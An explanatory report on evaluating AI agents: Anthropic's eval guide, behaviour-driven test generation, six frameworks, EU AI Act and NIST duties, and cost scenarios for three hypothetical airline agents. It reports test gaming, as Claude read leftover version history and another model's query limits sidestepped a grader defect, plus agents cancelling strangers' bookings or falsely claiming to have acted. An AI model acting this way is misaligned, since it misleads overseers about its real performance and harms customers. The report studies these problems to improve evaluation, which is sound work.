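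Ofir Press recommends making a new benchmark hard enough that the best models score between 0.1% and 10%. If the top model already scores 80%, there is little room to measure improvement. This is good advice for tracking progress, but a buyer who wants to forecast next month's results needs a test set of ordinary requests in their usual proportions, including the easy ones.

Regression checks also produce false alarms. If an agent passes each of 50 tasks 99% of the time, at least one task will fail in 39% of full test runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), so developers should rerun a failed task before looking for a cause. Regression checks suit B much better than A. B always solves the same 80 tasks, so a failure on any of them means something has changed. A fails a fifth of its runs on every task, so a single failure is no evidence of a fault.

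### Anthropic's nine steps

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, is a procedure for developers who have no tests yet. Its steps run from 0 to 8:

- Step 0: Start early, with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures.
- Step 1: Turn the checks that the team already does by hand into tasks, and add failures from the bug tracker and the support queue.
- Step 2: Write tasks so clear that two experts would independently give the same verdict, and keep a solution that passes each one. If a leading model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the task is probably broken.
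- Step 3: Include cases in which the agent should not act. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude chat product, it added questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Otherwise, a model that searched for everything would have scored well.
- Step 4: Start every run in a clean environment, with an agent that works much as it does in the real product. In some of Anthropic's own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left over from earlier runs.
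- Step 5: Grade with scripts where possible and model judges where necessary, and use people to check the judges. Ask a judge about one quality at a time, and let it answer "Unknown".
- Step 6: Read the transcripts.
- Step 7: Watch for tasks that have become too easy. Qodo, a code-review startup, saw little improvement in Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests were too short to show the model's gains on longer work.
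- Step 8: Give the tests an owner, and let the people closest to customers contribute tasks.

Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until somebody has read some of the transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher found that the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that nobody could reproduce certain results exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. HAL reported 77.8% for the same model in Claude Code before manual grading, which suggests that the change of scaffold raised the score more than the grading corrections did.

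Reading transcripts can also reveal that a good result is inflated. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, was about to report a large gain by a newer model. The transcripts showed that the model had started limiting the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Much of the gain disappeared once Buleandra fixed the defect.

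A team doesn't have to read every transcript. If a grading fault affects 5% of runs, a random sample of 60 transcripts has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected run, though the reader still has to recognise the fault.

In step 5, Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, but its example refund task requires the agent to verify the customer's identity. The advice and the example are consistent if the identity check is a business rule, like the airline's rule about opening the booking record.

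The guide includes little about statistics. Its 20 to 50 tasks are enough to detect only large changes, as Anthropic acknowledges. If an agent's results vary from run to run as A's do, and its developer runs 50 tasks once with each version, the developer has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 55% to 80%. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 85%, the developer needs about 900 runs of each version.

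The guide's evidence is the experience of Anthropic and its customers. Anthropic says that teams with good tests can adopt a new model in days while others need weeks, but it gives no measured comparison. Most of the steps take so little work that a developer can reasonably follow them without stronger evidence.

### Writing tests from expected behaviour

When a system has no users yet, and so no real failures to collect, evaluation can start from a description of the system. *Evaluating Compound AI Systems through Behaviors, Not Benchmarks* (Bhagat, Shastry and colleagues, 2025) starts this way. It borrows its method from software engineering, where a specification gives a situation, the user's action and the expected result. In one of the paper's specifications, a user asks an airline assistant for flight times between cities in different time zones. The assistant should notice the difference,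 convert the times and report both departure and arrival in the user's own zone.

The procedure has six steps:

1. A language model reads the system's description and writes 300 candidate specifications.
2. Software selects 30 of them. It turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and repeatedly adds the candidate that most improves a combined score for variety and for the number of source documents covered.
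3. The researchers drop specifications for which there are no suitable documents, which usually leaves 10 to 15.
4. For each remaining specification, software finds relevant documents and links those that mention the same name or share a field in a table. It then follows the links to form chains of five documents.
5. A language model uses each chain to write a conversation of seven questions with expected answers. Ten conversations give 70 questions per specification.
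6. Software corrects ambiguous items, a model checks that the questions fit the specification, and people check that they have answers.

Adding one candidate at a time works in step 2 because of diminishing returns. A specification about baggage adds a lot to an empty set but little to one that already has three like it. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the procedure comes close to the best possible selection. For the airline assistant, the chosen set covered 10 documents, compared with 8 for a random set. A simpler method, which picks specifications as unlike each other as possible, also covered 10, but its set was slightly less varied.

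The paper's main finding is that these tests produce failure rates twice as high as human-curated datasets do. For example, a celebrity-trivia assistant built on GPT-4o failed 63.2% of the questions about celebrities' political influence, but only 24.6% of those in QuAC, a dataset written by people. This compares a chosen scenario with the average of a whole dataset. The researchers also ran a fairer test, in which both sets of questions came from the same documents and people graded the answers:

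| Assistant | Questions from specifications | Human-curated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity trivia | 32% failed | 22% failed |
| Sports trivia | 44% failed | 32% failed |

On this comparison, the failure rate is about 1.4 times as high, and in two of the eight scenarios the human-curated questions were harder.

A high failure rate doesn't make a test good, since a wrong answer key can also cause high failure rates. Before the final human check, annotators rated 81% of the expected answers correct for celebrities and 84% for sports, compared with 87% and 90% of the human-curated answers. Ten annotators rated the airline scenarios 84% for realism but only 65% for relevance. The failure rates are therefore more useful to an airline for locating faults than for forecasting. For example, the airline assistant failed 78% of the questions about multi-city trips and 79% of those about time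 zones, so its developers could start with those topics.

Bhagat and colleagues test systems that answer questions but leave out complicated questions about policy, so their method would not cover the customer with the uninsured booking. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) extends the idea to agents that use tools. It keeps 40% to 60% of the tests hidden and lists five to seven realistic ways each agent might break, so that developers can see whether the tests would detect these failures.

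Choosing tests for coverage also becomes harder with agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that the usual methods divide inputs into classes and test a few from each. These methods require a stable list of inputs, actions and objectives, which an agent may not have. Tests can cover every document in the airline's manual and still miss most of what the agent might do with its cancellation tool.

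### Six frameworks compared

Anthropic's guide and behaviour-driven testing help developers find faults in a single system, while HAL and Mehta's CLEAR framework help buyers compare several systems. The Princeton profile, a set of reliability measures by Rabanser and colleagues, is most useful to anyone deciding how much an agent may do without supervision.

| Framework | What it tests | Measures | How it combines them | Evidence for it | What it omits |
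|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Filali and Bedar | Whatever the stated purpose requires | Chosen to fit the purpose | Thresholds that lead to decisions | A review of practice, no experiments | Tests of its own |
| Anthropic's guide | One agent under development | End state, rubric scores, turns, tokens, delay | All graders must pass, or a weighted total must reach a pass mark | Company and customer experience | Error bars |
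| Behaviour-driven testing | Systems that answer questions | Failure rate for each scenario | Keeps scenarios separate | Three assistants, with harder questions from the same documents | Actions, complex policies, cost |
| HAL | Models and scaffolds on public benchmarks | Accuracy, dollars, tokens | Pareto frontier | 21,730 runs | Latency, and in most cases repeated runs |
| CLEAR | Agents for office work | Cost, latency, efficacy, assurance, reliability | Weighted mean | Six agents, 300 tasks, opinions of 15 managers | Results from real use |
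| Princeton profile | Repeated and disturbed runs | Consistency, robustness, predictability, safety | Average of the first three, with safety apart | Two benchmarks, with 14 models by March 2026 and 15 later | Price, other scaffolds |

None of the six frameworks comes with evidence that systems chosen with its help perform better in real use. But they have different gaps, so the airline could combine them. It could take cost figures from a HAL-style test, run each task several times as the Princeton researchers do, and add scenarios from its own manual.

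### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes evaluation a legal duty for some companies, including providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 17* page, these providers must run a documented quality management system. It must set out how they will test the system before, during and after development, and how often. It must also cover risk management and monitoring after release. Article 17 does not specify a benchmark, metric or pass mark.

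This duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to ComplexDiscovery, the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

Technical standards are expected to supply some of the missing detail. A provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the first standard written for the Act, a standard for quality management systems. The Commission cited the standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It applies to every sector and concerns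 how a company manages quality, so it is unlikely to settle what success rate is good enough for a particular agent.

Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). This includes attacking the model to find its weaknesses. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. ComplexDiscovery reported in mid-2026 that the EU's AI Office was due to gain its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus did not change.

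The airline's chat agent probably falls under neither article. Handling cancellations is not among the Act's high-risk uses, and Article 55 requires the company that supplies the model to evaluate the model, but the agent's behaviour also depends on the scaffold, tools and policy that the airline adds.

### What NIST recommends

American guidance is voluntary. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations document their test sets, metrics and tools, but El Filali and Bedar note that it does not specify how much evaluation is enough.

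In 2026, NIST sought comments on three drafts of more specific evaluation guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the first, AI 800-2, on 30 January, with comments open until the end of March. The draft covers both language models and agents, and takes technical staff through three stages: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In August, NIST published a second draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. On 24 November, NIST asked for comments on the third, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

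Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) welcomes the draft but finds it too concerned with capability. It points out that NIST's own risk framework treats reliability as part of the foundation of trustworthy AI. The draft presents the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the comment calls for repeated runs to be a basic requirement. It also asks evaluators to report the worst outcomes as well as the average.

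In their comment, the researchers warn that an agent that is confident and right will look overconfident if the benchmark's answer key is wrong. When they removed flawed tasks from τ-bench, predictability scores rose for almost every agent. An evaluator who adds reliability measures to a bad benchmark may therefore get numbers that are even less trustworthy than its accuracy scores.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left agent evaluations out of its July guide because they raise extra questions about reliability, scaffolds and test environments. The guide refers readers to AI 800-2 and to Rabanser and colleagues, among others.

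### Should the law name a metric?

El Filali and Bedar complain that the AI Act requires evaluation without defining it technically, which leaves each provider to define it. If B were a high-risk system, its vendor could write a procedure for weekly accuracy tests, follow it and never count the bookings that B cancels for strangers. The testing clause of Article 17 would not obviously forbid this, though the duty to manage risks might.

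They also answer their own complaint by noting that evaluation changes so fast, and depends so much on how a system works, that a fixed metric in law would soon be obsolete. Anthropic notes, for example, that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in a year. If lawmakers had adopted τ-bench's airline tasks as a legal test in 2024, an agent that did nothing would have scored 38%. A legal target would also give every provider a reason to train for that test.

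Risks also differ between products, so no single pass mark would suit both a chatbot and an agent. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* compares a chatbot that invents a refund policy with an agent that processes the wrong refund or falsely claims to have acted.

This is a strong argument against writing scores into law, but a much weaker one against requiring good procedure. A regulator could demand the number of runs, the score of an agent that does nothing, a human check of the grader and a description of the worst violation. These requirements would make sense for almost any benchmark and would still apply as models improve. El Filali and Bedar describe a related approach at the US Food and Drug Administration, which judges whether evidence is credible for a stated use and sets no fixed threshold.

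Leaving the details to standards also works only if the standards arrive in time. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, ten weeks before the Commission cited the first standard. The complaint was justified at least on timing, because without the postponement providers would have had to comply before they had any cited standard to follow.

### Choosing among A, B and C

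An evaluator who starts from a stated use can ignore many of the measures. The examples of three hypothetical users, each considering the airline agents, show how many measures each can ignore.

A travel agency wants an agent to draft bookings, and its software checks every draft before anything takes effect. The check catches all errors, including policy violations, and the agency can retry failed drafts. With up to four attempts, A succeeds 99.8% of the time at an average cost of $0.125. Retrying doesn't help B or C. If staff fix the remaining failures for $5 each, A costs $0.13 per booking plus the cost of the checks. B costs $1.32 and C $1.54, even if the agency skips the checks and sends the bookings they can't handle straight to staff. A is therefore the best choice as long as a check costs less than about $0.95.

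Suppose an airline wants an agent to cancel bookings without human review. Each cancelled seat goes back on sale at once, so nobody can catch a mistake in time, and Rabanser and colleagues' stricter standard for unsupervised agents applies. This rules out agent B, which cancels strangers' bookings, and agent A, because nobody can predict which fifth of its runs will fail. The remaining option is agent C, with staff taking the kinds of request it can't handle.

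The airline should first make sure that C's clean record isn't luck. To be 95% confident that C commits grave violations in fewer than one run in 10,000, the airline needs about 30,000 runs without one, which would cost $1,500. If the airline can't tell in advance which requests C will fail, it should keep its staff on cancellations.

A small travel club has $500 to answer 10,000 routine questions. If the system fails on a question, the member looks up the answer on the club's website.

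| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that $500 pays for | 5,000 | 1,250 | 10,000 |
| Expected successes | 4,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 |

C is the best choice if failures cost the club nothing. But if each failure costs f dollars to put right, a question costs $0.05 + 0.3f with C and $0.10 + 0.2f with A, leaving aside violations. The two are equal at f = $0.50, so on a tight budget C is the better choice only if a failure costs less than 50 cents. The club has to find out what a failure costs before it chooses.
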